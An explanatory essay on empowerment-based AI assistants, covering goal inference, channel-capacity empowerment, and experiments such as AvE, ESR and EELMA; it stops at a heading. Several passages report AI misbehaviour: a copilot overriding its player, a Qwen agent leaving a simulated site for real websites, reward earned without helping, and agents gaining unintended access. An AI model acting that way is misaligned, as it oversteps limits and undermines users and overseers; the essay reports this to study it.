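# Empowerment-based assistance: modelling what people can do instead of what they want

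## What does it mean to help a person without knowing what they want?

Empowerment-based assistance is a way of designing AI assistants to increase what a person can bring about, without first working out what that person wants. It uses a measure from information theory to address a problem from research on machines that serve people whose goals the machines cannot observe. Researchers have tried it in simulated grid worlds and in computer games with human players. Some theorists now propose it as an aim for AI systems in general, partly because they worry that automation will gradually take control away from people. The person or group that such a system serves and answers to is called its principal.

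*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person in a corridor with four closed doors, A to D. She wants to go through C, but only a robot can open the doors. One kind of robot predicts from her movements which door she is heading for and opens it. In this example, it wrongly predicts B, and opening B doesn't help her. Another kind doesn't estimate her goal and opens whichever doors add to the places she can reach. Door A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C, so this robot opens only B and C. She can then go through C, even though the robot never inferred that she wanted to.

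The second robot has been a little wasteful, since nobody needed door B. It has also left her to do the walking herself. Du and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows exactly where someone wants to go must choose how to help. If heavy objects block a hallway, it can move them or carry the person past them. Either may be appropriate, depending on the context, but an assistant that works through empowerment will tend to clear the path.

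### Guessing the goal

The first robot does goal inference, which means it works out a person's actual goal from her actions so that it can help her reach it. Robots like this usually use Bayesian inference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the robot as holding a probability for each candidate goal and updating them all after every human action. Suppose B and C start at one half each, and the robot's model says that people bound for B step left 80% of the time, while people bound for C step left 40% of the time because there are two routes to C. If the person steps left, the probability of B rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67, and a second step left raises it to 0.8. If she was taking the long route to C, the robot now favours the wrong door by four to one, even though its arithmetic is correct.

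More steps would probably make her goal clear, but help is of little use once she is already at the door. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same problem for a helper that has to guess which coloured blocks a person means to put together. If it guesses late, there is little left to help with, but an early wrong guess can waste a lot of work because the helper pursues the wrong goal and then has to change course.

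Assistance games state the problem in a general form. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The human knows the reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, but the robot has only a prior, a starting probability for each candidate rule. Sharing a person's reward does not mean copying her desires. A robot that sees her want coffee every morning should learn to fetch it for her, not to want coffee itself.

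The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example, she first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, she would make two paperclips when working alone, worth 1.04. But a robot that expects her to act as if alone, and that began with all values equally likely, would conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips. It would make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which loses 0.04 on her own turn but shows the robot more accurately what she values.

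For years researchers could only solve small assistance games, with fewer than 20 candidate goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) handled more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals with an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan. A simulated builder working alone finished about 71% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant, the pair finished about 80%, and the builder placed or broke only 158 blocks. Human players also needed fewer actions with the assistant's help. So goal inference can work even when the number of possible goals is very large. However, the test was easier in one respect, because every goal was an arrangement of blocks on a grid, which the assistant could represent.

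### When the right goal is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides by the total over all the candidates, so their probabilities always add up to one. If the robot's list holds A, B and D but not C, each step the person takes towards C can only move probability among A, B and D. Tracking uncertainty carefully doesn't prevent this. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) attributes the problem to robots being built to infer which hypothesis is right without checking whether any of them is. In its example, a household robot arm is carrying a cup, and its owner, who wants cups kept close to the table, keeps pushing the arm down. The robot's hypotheses about what people care about don't include distance from the table, so it treats the push as evidence about something else.

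Bobu and colleagues address this problem by having the robot estimate a number, β, along with the person's goal. β measures how closely her actions follow the goal the robot attributes to her. At β = 0 the modelled person acts at random, and as β grows she comes closer to acting perfectly. If the goals on the robot's list fit her behaviour only at a very low β, the robot has reason to suspect that her real goal is missing from the list. They concede that this will not always work. The more goals a robot can consider, the more often a wrong one will explain a push fairly well, and the robot will treat whatever that goal leaves unexplained as noise.

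In a corridor with four doors, asking her which one she wants is plainly the better method, and recent work on assistance games builds assistants that ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) covers assistants that ask a user clarifying questions before they act and accept corrections afterwards. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) drops the fixed list of goals. Instead, a language model proposes new candidates after each round of conversation and removes those that no longer fit.

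The case for doing without goals is stronger when there is no time to ask about them or when the answer would be of little use. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that people act in ways that poorly serve their stated goals, do not always know their goals, and change them. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) go further and design their method so that it never relies on learning a particular person's current goal because, they argue, goals shift and observation may not be able to identify them. These problems make wrong guesses more likely, by an amount that surely varies from task to task, but they do not make inference useless.

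### Measuring what a person can bring about

The second robot needs a score for "more places she can get to", and this line of work starts with a score called empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general-purpose aim for animals and machines, with evolution rather than assistants in mind. They illustrated it with the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players noticed that, other things being equal, it is better to have more available moves.

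Counting moves is too crude, because two moves may have the same result and one move may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the world as a communication channel. The action is the signal that goes in, and what happens afterwards is the signal that comes out. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that seeing the result tells an observer, on average, about which action the agent took. (One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options.) If every action leads to the same result, the result tells the observer nothing and the mutual information is zero. If every action has its own unmistakable result, the observer can read the action off exactly. With A for the action and S′ for the resulting state:

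```
I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)
```

Here H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the result beforehand, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action.

This quantity depends on how often the agent picks each action. Empowerment removes the dependence by taking the largest value over every possible way of picking, which information theorists call the capacity of the channel:

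```
empowerment = max I(A; S′), over all probability distributions p(a) on actions
```

A can also stand for a sequence of several actions, in which case S′ is the state at the end of it.

The person now faces four open doors to four different rooms, and each of her actions reliably takes her through one of them. If she picks the doors equally often, H(S′) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Her action determines the room, so H(S′ | A) is zero and her empowerment is 2 bits. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states she can reach.

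The same count explains the second robot's choice in Du and colleagues' corridor drawing. If staying in the corridor counts as one option, she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits when all the doors are closed. Opening B gives her 1 bit, and opening both B and C gives her log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Opening A and D as well adds nothing, since one is too small for her and the other leads nowhere new.

Unreliable actions lower the score. Suppose she has two actions, left and right, and each misfires one time in ten, taking her to the other room. If she picks them equally often, she ends up in each room equally often, so H(S′) is 1 bit. The uncertainty about the room that remains once her action is known is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.53 bits, and by symmetry no other way of picking gives more. This is only a little over half the 1 bit that reliable actions would give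 her. If her actions misfired half the time, her score would be zero, even though she could still end up in either room.

The maximum in the definition is used to score a situation, not to predict what anyone will do. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) stress this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, where they restate empowerment for a person who watches what happens and adjusts as she goes. (Where results are certain, their version counts the distinguishable paths through the world instead of the end states.) Someone who goes left 80% of the time has the same 0.53 bits of empowerment as before, but her actions carry only about 0.36 bits. The lower figure is a one-step example of effective empowerment, the measure used in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which is the information a person's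 actions carry into future states given how she actually behaves. An assistant can compute the higher figure from a list of her available actions and their effects, but it also needs evidence of how she behaves to compute the lower one.

S′ can also be defined in more than one way. In the 2005 definition, it is the reading of the agent's own sensors. Under that definition, being able to make a particular neuron in your brain fire adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive any result, directly or indirectly, even if a neurosurgeon could see it firing. Du and colleagues use the state of the world instead, so the assistant doesn't have to model what the person perceives.

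The formula doesn't include the person's goals, so it can give more weight to control over things she doesn't care about. Three light switches that she can set freely have eight combinations and so give her 3 bits, one more than the four doors, even if she cares a great deal about the rooms and not at all about the lights. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily bad, in that the score can rank an assistant that gives a person control only over things irrelevant to all her possible goals above one that lets her attain any of them. Heitzig and Potham likewise object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Their own measure is based on how well a person could attain each of many possible goals. In the simplest case, where she can choose any of k different goals and be sure of attaining it, their measure gives log₂ k, the same as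 the simple count.

### What the robot has to know about her

Both robots contain a human model, meaning any part of an AI system that represents or predicts people, but their models represent quite different things about her. A capability model represents which actions a person can take and what those actions would cause. The assistant in the grid-world simulations of Du and colleagues has a capability model. It assumes that the person can step into any free neighbouring square, and it has no information about her goal or how she chooses her steps.

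A behaviour model predicts what a person will do in a given situation. The Minecraft assistant uses a neural network to predict the builder's actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games need such a model because an assistant that misreads how people communicate may serve them badly. A preference model describes which outcomes a person wants, and how much. The robot's estimate of how much the human values a paperclip relative to a staple is a very small preference model.

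Heitzig and Potham use a goal-conditioned behaviour model, which does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It describes what a person would do if she wanted room B, what she would do if she wanted room C, and so on through many possible goals, with no belief about which of them she has. But the 80% and 40% in the corridor arithmetic were also a goal-conditioned behaviour model, and once a robot had those figures and a prior, it could start guessing at her goal after observing a single step.

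Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its principal understand, correct, redirect and stop it, and to help them do so. If a corrigible robot opens the wrong door, it will shut the door when its principal tells it to. Heitzig and Potham say that most work treats corrigibility as a separate requirement. They hope it will instead follow from an objective that protects human power.

How much a system knows about people affects its safety as well as its usefulness. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant call for more research on building advanced AI without human models, because a system that predicts people well is close in design to one that manipulates them, and because human approval is weaker evidence of good work when the system has a model of what humans approve of. Their central example is a model that predicts people's yes-or-no verdicts on descriptions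 of outcomes. Their warning may not apply to a record of which doors a person fits through. Even so, a capability model could be weaker than a model of what people want without being safer, since anyone who wanted to confine the person in the corridor would need the same facts about the doors.

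## How did the first empowerment-based assistants work, and did they help?

Klyubin and colleagues, including Polani, had proposed empowerment as a measure that an agent increases for itself. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Salge and Polani proposed that a robot should also increase the empowerment of the person it works with. The three laws come from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that duty, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other laws.

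Salge and Polani objected that Asimov's laws of robotics depend on words. Robots could not work out what counts as harm, which lawyers still argue about. A robot required to obey any order would also have to understand it. They thought the usual fallback, an off switch, was too crude, because a robot that stops in the middle of a vital job can hurt somebody. They wanted a quantity that a robot could compute from a model of the effects of actions.

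### Three laws as three channels

They used channel capacity for all three laws and changed only whose actions and whose senses it connected. Human empowerment is the channel capacity from the person's actions to what she later senses. The robot chooses its own actions to keep her empowerment high, which replaces the law against harm. In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way, but the robot can stand in the beam unharmed. Her empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam, because she can then walk past, and low when the robot crowds her and gets in her way. The calculation covers only a short period ahead, so the robot has no reason to block the beam until she is near enough to get past it in that time.

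Human-to-robot empowerment measures how much the person's actions can affect what the robot senses, and it serves as a rough substitute for obedience. Salge and Polani added it because a robot might otherwise drift away from the person it serves. In one simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see her, so places with a clear line of sight score highly. Any consistent response raises the score, no matter which movement triggers it, and she could learn to direct the robot by gesture. Salge and Polani decided against the reverse measure, how much the robot's actions can affect what the person senses, partly because it could reward the robot for taking control away from her.

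Robot empowerment measures how much the robot's actions can affect what its own sensors detect. It serves as a proxy for self-protection, since a broken robot can't affect anything. Even this measure depends on predicting people, because the simulated robot shuts down whenever a person comes within a set distance. A better forecast of where she will walk therefore leaves the robot with more empowerment. Salge and two colleagues had met a similar problem with a companion character in a dungeon game. The character treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting it, so it avoided standing anywhere the player might fire. They made it less inclined to flee by having it assume that the player would not kill it.

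Salge and Polani did not settle how to weigh the three measures. Under a strict ranking like Asimov's, a robot would in practice act only on human empowerment, because it could nearly always increase it slightly. The companion in the dungeon game used a weighted sum instead. It saved itself first, let the player take minor damage, and then killed the attackers. This breaks Asimov's order, though the player may well prefer minor damage to losing the companion. Salge and Polani conjectured, but did not test, that human empowerment alone would produce the other two behaviours over a long enough period, since a working and responsive robot gives the person more options later.

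The robot in this scheme has to identify the person, know which actions she can take and how she perceives the world, and predict what her actions would cause. In their simulations, Salge and Polani assumed the robot already knew all this. The person could move about and sensed only her own position, so a robot with that model protects only her freedom of movement. It might stop a bullet, but it would need to plan much further ahead to accept a restriction now for the sake of her freedom later, as environmental laws do.

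### Adding a person's empowerment to the reward

By their own account, Du and colleagues were the first to use the idea successfully with real users, three years later. Their method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), drops the robot and human-to-robot measures and adds the person's empowerment to whatever reward the assistant already has:

```
R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E_human(s_h)
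```

Here s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the person. R_original covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and E_human is the estimate of the person's empowerment. The non-negative weight c_emp sets how much that estimate counts. The assistant uses reinforcement learning to find, by trial and error, the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. It has no model of how the person chooses actions, so it treats those actions as part of how the world changes.

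In a small grid where each move has only one possible result, the assistant estimates E_human by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves from the current state, counting the distinct states in which they end, and taking the logarithm of that count. A person with blocks on all sides scores zero, and moving a block out of her way raises the score.

Counting end states fails when positions are continuous, because nearly every simulated run ends somewhere slightly different. Better estimates of empowerment existed, but they were too slow to run while a person played a game. Du and colleagues therefore used a faster proxy. A program simulates several sequences of random actions from the current state and returns the variance of the end states. A wider spread gives a larger bonus. Researchers had already mapped empowerment for a swinging pendulum, and the proxy, like empowerment itself, was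 highest when the pendulum was balanced upright.

Variance can still be a poor proxy for empowerment. A person who can reach any of four rooms in a row, one metre apart, has 2 bits of empowerment, and her position has a variance of 1.25 square metres if she picks the rooms equally often. With two rooms ten metres apart, she has only 1 bit, but the variance is 25 square metres. Variance also includes spread that she didn't cause. If trying to go left or right takes her the wrong way half the time, her empowerment is zero, but she still ends up in each room equally often when she acts at random, so the variance is the same as if her actions were reliable.

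Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes that noise is small and equally strong everywhere. An anonymous reviewer of their paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asked what would happen with a robotic wheelchair. Using a pedestrian crossing almost always gets the occupant to the other side, while jaywalking has many possible outcomes, so the proxy would presumably score jaywalking higher.

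### Clearing a path in a grid

Du and colleagues compared AvE with goal inference in a grid where a simulated person heads straight for a goal square. She cannot move the blocks in her way, but the assistant can move a block into any free square next to it. Both assistants see her and the blocks but not the goal. The only other information the AvE assistant has is an assumption about which squares she can step into. The goal-inference assistant also has a list of possible goals.

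In one scenario, four blocks surround her in the centre of the grid, and in another, two blocks shut her into a corner. The results below come from 100 trials with randomly placed goals. A trial fails if she has not reached the goal after 1,000 steps, and the average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in the centre | Person trapped in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Knows her goal | 100%, 1.91 steps | 100%, 4.1 steps |
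| Goal inference, two candidates including her goal | 100%, 2.57 steps | 100%, 4.35 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates without her goal | 55%, 3.3 steps | 92%, 4.51 steps |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50%, 2.27 steps | 90%, 4.35 steps |
| Empowerment by counting | 100%, 4.8 steps | 100%, 5.24 steps |
| Variance proxy | 100%, 6.71 steps | 99%, 8.79 steps |

Goal inference works better than AvE when its list of possible goals is short and includes hers. In that case it never fails, and from the centre it gets her to the goal in just over half as many steps as AvE. When the list is wrong or very long, goal inference fails in about half the trials from the centre, while AvE always succeeds. The gap is much smaller from the corner, where goal inference still succeeds at least 90% of the time.

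The failures occurred because an assistant that was mistaken or unsure about the goal sometimes put a block on top of it. The person then waited beside the block. Because she had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more, and the block stayed there until time ran out. AvE doesn't get stuck this way because moving the block away from her increases the number of squares she can reach. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that would infer goals but could switch to empowerment when it got stuck.

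These failures are stronger evidence against this particular goal-inference assistant than against goal inference in general. Even when every square was a candidate, so that her real goal was on the list, the assistant failed half the time. But standing still beside one block is a strong clue about where somebody wants to go, and a better behaviour model could have used it. One of the NeurIPS reviewers also complained that the paper did not explain exactly how the assistant updated its probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues' later Minecraft assistant handled vastly more goals, so a long list alone need not make inference fail.

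### Sharing the controls of a lunar lander

The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People find it very hard. Du and colleagues gave each player a copilot, a program that receives every control input and can replace it. The copilot had readings of the lander's position, speed and tilt, and a record of the player's last 20 inputs, but no information about where the flags were.

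Its training reward, however, depended on landing between them. Du and colleagues added the variance bonus to this reward. They computed the bonus from ten random simulated flights at each state and multiplied it by a coefficient, c_emp, of 0.001. A second copilot had the same reward without the bonus. Training therefore favoured inferring the player's destination from her inputs in both copilots, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training implicitly attempts that inference. One reviewer thought the result resembled a combination of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented help, which seems right.

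The player and the copilot control the same lander, so the bonus measures how far the lander can move from its current state under random inputs, whoever supplies them. This is not quite the player's own empowerment. When Du and colleagues set c_emp too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover instead of landing.

The first tests paired both copilots with simulated pilots, made by impairing a trained pilot that landed 58.2% of the time. One simulated pilot took a wrong action 30% of the time. It landed in 11.6% of games alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot, and 30.7% with the copilot that had the bonus. Another repeated its previous action 85% of the time. Both copilots raised its success rate from 11.9% to about 38%, so the bonus made almost no difference. Two more pilots, one that did nothing and one that never used the main thruster, could not land alone. Each landed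 in about 10% of games with the bonus copilot, compared with 5.9% and 2.8% respectively with the ordinary one.

Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, after 25 practice games. Du and colleagues varied which copilot came first and did not tell the players how the two differed. On average, players landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it. This is good evidence that the bonus improved the copilot, since a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 such studies if the bonus had no effect. The study did not report how often the same people landed alone, so it does not show how much either copilot helped.

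The survey results were weaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, players rated whether they had enough control over the lander at an average of 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it. The survey made seven such comparisons, and the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons. It raises the p-value for the difference in control from 0.025, which would usually count as significant, to 0.175, which is too high to rule out chance. Only one difference was still significant after the correction. Players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55).

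So players landed more often, but the study does not show that they felt more in control. Their comments suggest this is because the copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the lander but left them with less control over the side thrusters, though most could work with that. Without the bonus, the copilot sometimes took over and flew away from the flags. Even with the bonus, when asked whether the copilot often overrode useful inputs, players gave an average of 4.5, slightly above the middle of the scale.

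The copilot was also given more information about people than the grid assistant was. It had the player's controls and recent inputs, as well as the landing reward, which assumes that the player wants to land between the flags. Before it played with people, it had also trained for 500 games with the simulated pilot that repeats its actions. Du and colleagues then kept training it as each person played, though one reviewer doubted that it would learn much from 50 more games.

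Both tests were fairly easy cases for empowerment. The conference's summary of the reviews of Du and colleagues' paper called the test domains simplistic, and one reviewer noted that, in both, having more reachable states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. Researchers have since applied the method to larger tasks and to language models.

### Counting choices without seeing actions

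Calculating empowerment requires knowing which action led to which result, but an observer can often see where somebody goes without knowing which actions were available to her. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) avoids this requirement with an agent that watches another agent, the leader, and learns from the sequence of states the leader passes through. The watching agent then acts to give the leader more choice.

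The first assistants measured choice in three ways. One is the number of states the leader can reach within a given number of steps. Another is the entropy of the leader's future state, meaning how uncertain an observer is about where it will be. The third takes the least computation because it covers only the next step. If each action leads to a different state, this measure equals the entropy of the leader's next action.

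If the result of each action is fully predictable, the logarithm of the number of reachable states equals the leader's empowerment, and the entropy of its future state equals its effective empowerment. For example, a person who chooses between two reliable doors and takes the left one 80% of the time has 1 bit of empowerment, but the entropy of where she ends up is only 0.72 bits. If the doors are unreliable, both measures have the same weakness as the variance proxy, because they include variation in where she ends up that she did not cause.

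An assistant that learns from observed movements may also mistake a person's preference for a limit on what she can do. If she never goes left because she dislikes the left-hand room, her movements look the same as those of someone who cannot get into it.

The experiments used simulated leaders. In small grid scenes, the agent could help the leader by opening a door or by not blocking a dead end. The larger tests were a foraging game and a game of tag in which pursuers chase the leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that their agents performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate with the leader, and in some cases better.

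For foraging and tag, however, the researchers computed the reward directly from the leader's policy, which gives the probability of each of its actions in each situation. The agent did not need to know the leader's goal, but its training depended on an exact model of the leader's behaviour. This was easy to supply because the leader was a program. An assistant for a person would have to estimate the policy from the person's actions.

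## How was the method extended to larger tasks and to language models?

The first assistants estimated a person's options by simulating random actions or by using an exact copy of her policy. Neither approach works well in a large world with a real person. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues replaced the simulations with neural networks that learn from records of the person and the assistant acting together, a method they call Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). A successor representation encodes which states are likely to follow the current one.

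ESR also changes what the assistant tries to increase. It uses effective empowerment, which reflects how the person actually behaves, instead of the maximum she could achieve. Myers and colleagues chose it partly because it is easier to estimate. An assistant can watch what a person does, but it can't watch what she would do if she used all her options to the full. They add up her influence over the whole interaction:

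```
effective empowerment = E[ Σ γᵗ · I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t) ],  summed over steps t = 0, 1, 2, ...
```

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the person's action, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. E is the average over the ways the interaction could go. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead s⁺ tends to lie and how much later steps count. At γ = 0.9, s⁺ is about ten steps away on average. Because later steps count, the assistant has a reason to act now so that the person has more influence later. Myers and colleagues also tried an assistant that considered only the current step, and it did far worse.

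### Turning predictions into a reward

Mutual information compares two predictions of the future, one made with knowledge of the person's action and one made without it. Suppose again that she chooses between two reliable doors and takes the left one 80% of the time. When she goes left, an observer who knows her action is certain she will be in the left-hand room, while one who doesn't gives that room a probability of 80%. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities, log₂(1 / 0.8), is 0.32 bits. When she goes right, the same comparison gives log₂(1 / 0.2), or 2.32 bits. The average, weighted by how often she takes each door, is 0.72 bits, which is her effective empowerment over one step.

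If the doors misfire half the time, both observers make the same prediction and the score is zero, so ESR avoids the flaw in Du and colleagues' variance proxy.

A large world has too many possible futures for ESR to calculate these probabilities directly, so it trains three neural networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers. The network φ takes the state, the robot's action and the person's action, φ′ takes only the state and the robot's action, and ψ takes a future state. To score how well a future fits a given moment, ESR computes the inner product of ψ's list and one of the other two, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

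The networks learn these scores by contrast. A program takes a batch of moments from recorded play, together with a state that really came after each one. It then adjusts the networks so that they match each moment to its own future and each future to its own moment. If x_i is the list for moment i, and y_j is the list for future j, training raises

```
log( exp(x_i · y_i) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j) )
```

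and a matching term with the roles of moments and futures exchanged. The value is high when the real pair scores well and the mismatched pairs score badly. After enough training, each score approximates the logarithm of how much likelier a future is after this moment than in general, apart from a constant:

```
φ(s, a_R, a_H) · ψ(s⁺)  ≈  log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺) ] − c₁
φ′(s, a_R) · ψ(s⁺)      ≈  log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R) / P(s⁺) ] − c₂
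```

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels P(s⁺), the overall likelihood of that future. The difference is the assistant's reward:

```
reward = φ(s, a_R, a_H) · ψ(s⁺) − φ′(s, a_R) · ψ(s⁺)
       ≈ log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R) ] + constant
```

This is the comparison between the two observers in the door example. The constant does not change which behaviour is best, so the assistant can use ordinary reinforcement learning to increase the reward. φ′ does not see the person's action, so it can predict the future only by learning what she usually does. It therefore contains a rough model of her behaviour, although Myers and colleagues say that their method does not assume a human model.

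### An average, not a maximum

Each action a person could take leads to its own probability distribution over futures. Myers and colleagues describe the person's empowerment as the size of this set of distributions. They state that mutual information equals the distance from the average distribution to the furthest one, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one distribution differs from another.

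That is true only if she picks her actions in the proportions that carry the most information. In the door example, the two KL divergences are 0.32 and 2.32 bits, and the mutual information is their weighted average, 0.72 bits, well below the larger divergence. If she picked the doors equally often, both divergences and the mutual information would be 1 bit. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with three of the same authors, defines effective empowerment as this average.

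Somebody who always takes the left door has an effective empowerment of zero whether the right door is open or locked, so an assistant maximizing effective empowerment gains nothing by unlocking it. Myers and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the assistant concentrates on what the person tends to do rather than on every conceivable option. But the person may have stopped trying the right door because it was always locked, and an assistant that learns from their habits would have no reason to open it. Effective empowerment also rises if the person becomes less predictable, so an assistant could increase it by changing how they choose.

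### Does more influence bring more reward?

Myers and colleagues give what they believe is the first formal link between increasing empowerment and increasing reward. They model the person as having a reward function and choosing better actions more often, to a degree set by a number β. At β = 0, she would choose at random. J is the average reward she obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1. For γ close enough to 1, their theorem is

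```
√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) · J,   where e ≈ 2.718
```

If this holds, a person with a lot of effective empowerment must also be getting at least a certain amount of reward on average.

The theorem averages over an assumed population whose reward functions are spread evenly over every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among all the states of the world. In a kitchen, someone from this population would be as likely to value a particular arrangement of onions on the floor as a finished soup. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that the method will help any particular person. Myers and colleagues note that other populations would need a correction term favouring the states that people are more likely to value, and supplying it would take some knowledge of preferences.

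The theorem also conflicts with a small example. Since J cannot exceed 1, the theorem implies that effective empowerment cannot exceed (β / e)², which is about 0.2 bits at β = 1. Suppose a person with β = 1 faces four doors, each leading to a room she can never leave. Her preferences affect her choice only weakly, so she picks among the doors almost evenly. The room she ends up in shows which door she took, so her choice carries nearly 2 bits, about ten times the limit.

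The theorem's stated condition allows this case, since she can reach every room from where she starts. The proof needs the stronger assumption that, far enough ahead, a given person's whereabouts follow the same long-run pattern whatever she does now. This is reasonable if she can always walk back out of a room. But then knowing which door she takes now barely helps predict where she will be a thousand steps later, so her effective empowerment over that horizon is close to zero and the theorem guarantees her almost no reward. If she cannot always walk back out, the theorem is false in the corridor.

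Ji and colleagues have since proved a more careful result about potential empowerment, the maximum that Klyubin and colleagues originally defined. In a world with finitely many states, the potential empowerment of a state sets a minimum on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a reward function it learns about later. The result again assumes a population of reward functions that favours no direction over another. If people care about some differences between states more than others, a state with high empowerment may not help them adapt at all. In worlds with continuous states, even unlimited empowerment can bring an arbitrarily small benefit.

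Information is also the same whether a person gets what she wants or reliably gets something else. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that swapping the outcomes among a person's goals leaves the information unchanged, even if she then never attains any of them. For example, a corridor in which every door leads to the wrong room would score as highly as one in which every door leads to the right room, if she kept choosing doors as before.

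### Helping a simulated cook

The theorem gives ESR little support, so the case for it rests on experiments. Myers and colleagues first tested it on Du and colleagues' block-moving grid, increasing the number of blocks from two to as many as ten. With two blocks, ESR took longer to learn than Du and colleagues' method, AvE, but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

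The larger test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The comparison included a reward-inference assistant, which tried to recover the cook's reward function from behaviour. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
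| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens, but its lead over the other trained assistants overstates how well it did. Reward inference did no better than a random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in Cramped Room, so it was a weak baseline. The random assistant is the more informative comparison, and ESR beat it by 32%, 21% and 40% respectively. Myers and colleagues did not report a score for an assistant that knew the recipe, so it is hard to tell how much of the possible help ESR provided.

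In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until the other cook put an onion in an empty pot, then add another onion to that pot, even though a second pot was already nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the cook's lead, and it does look more like helping with what she has started than trying to finish a dish as quickly as possible.

The other cook was a behavioural clone, a neural network that imitates recorded human play. ESR's assistant learns by trial and error alongside the person it is meant to help, so it needs a partner for as long as training takes. A clone can practise with it for that long, and the clone's habits don't change in response. The assistant also has to see the person's actions and observe the same things she does. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might find a way to earn reward without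 helping.

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates an agent's empowerment from previously recorded data, which reduces the need for trial and error. The agent in this method is exploring for itself, not assisting a person.

### Measuring influence in text

Language models read and write text, which can describe the same situation in many different words. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) adapted contrastive estimation to this setting in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their program, EELMA, turns text into lists of numbers and estimates how much the language model's own actions affect what it later reads. The aim is to measure the model's abilities without writing a test for every task.

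On simulated websites, agents with higher estimated empowerment usually did better at their tasks, but the exceptions are more relevant to assistance. In 40% of its attempts, the model Qwen left the simulated copy of Reddit for real websites. It visited many different pages and had high estimated empowerment, but it failed at its tasks. In a customer-service test, small models invented many kinds of invalid command, and each produced its own error message. EELMA counted this as influence because the message depended on the command. An assistant using the same measure might presumably mistake a person's varied errors for control.

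Song and colleagues also studied agents that had to find a username and password before they could use a website's administration pages. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when an agent typed valid details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. The estimate can be negative because it only approximates mutual information, which never is. They suggest using jumps in estimated empowerment to detect when an agent gains more access than anyone intended.

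### Finishing only the predictable part

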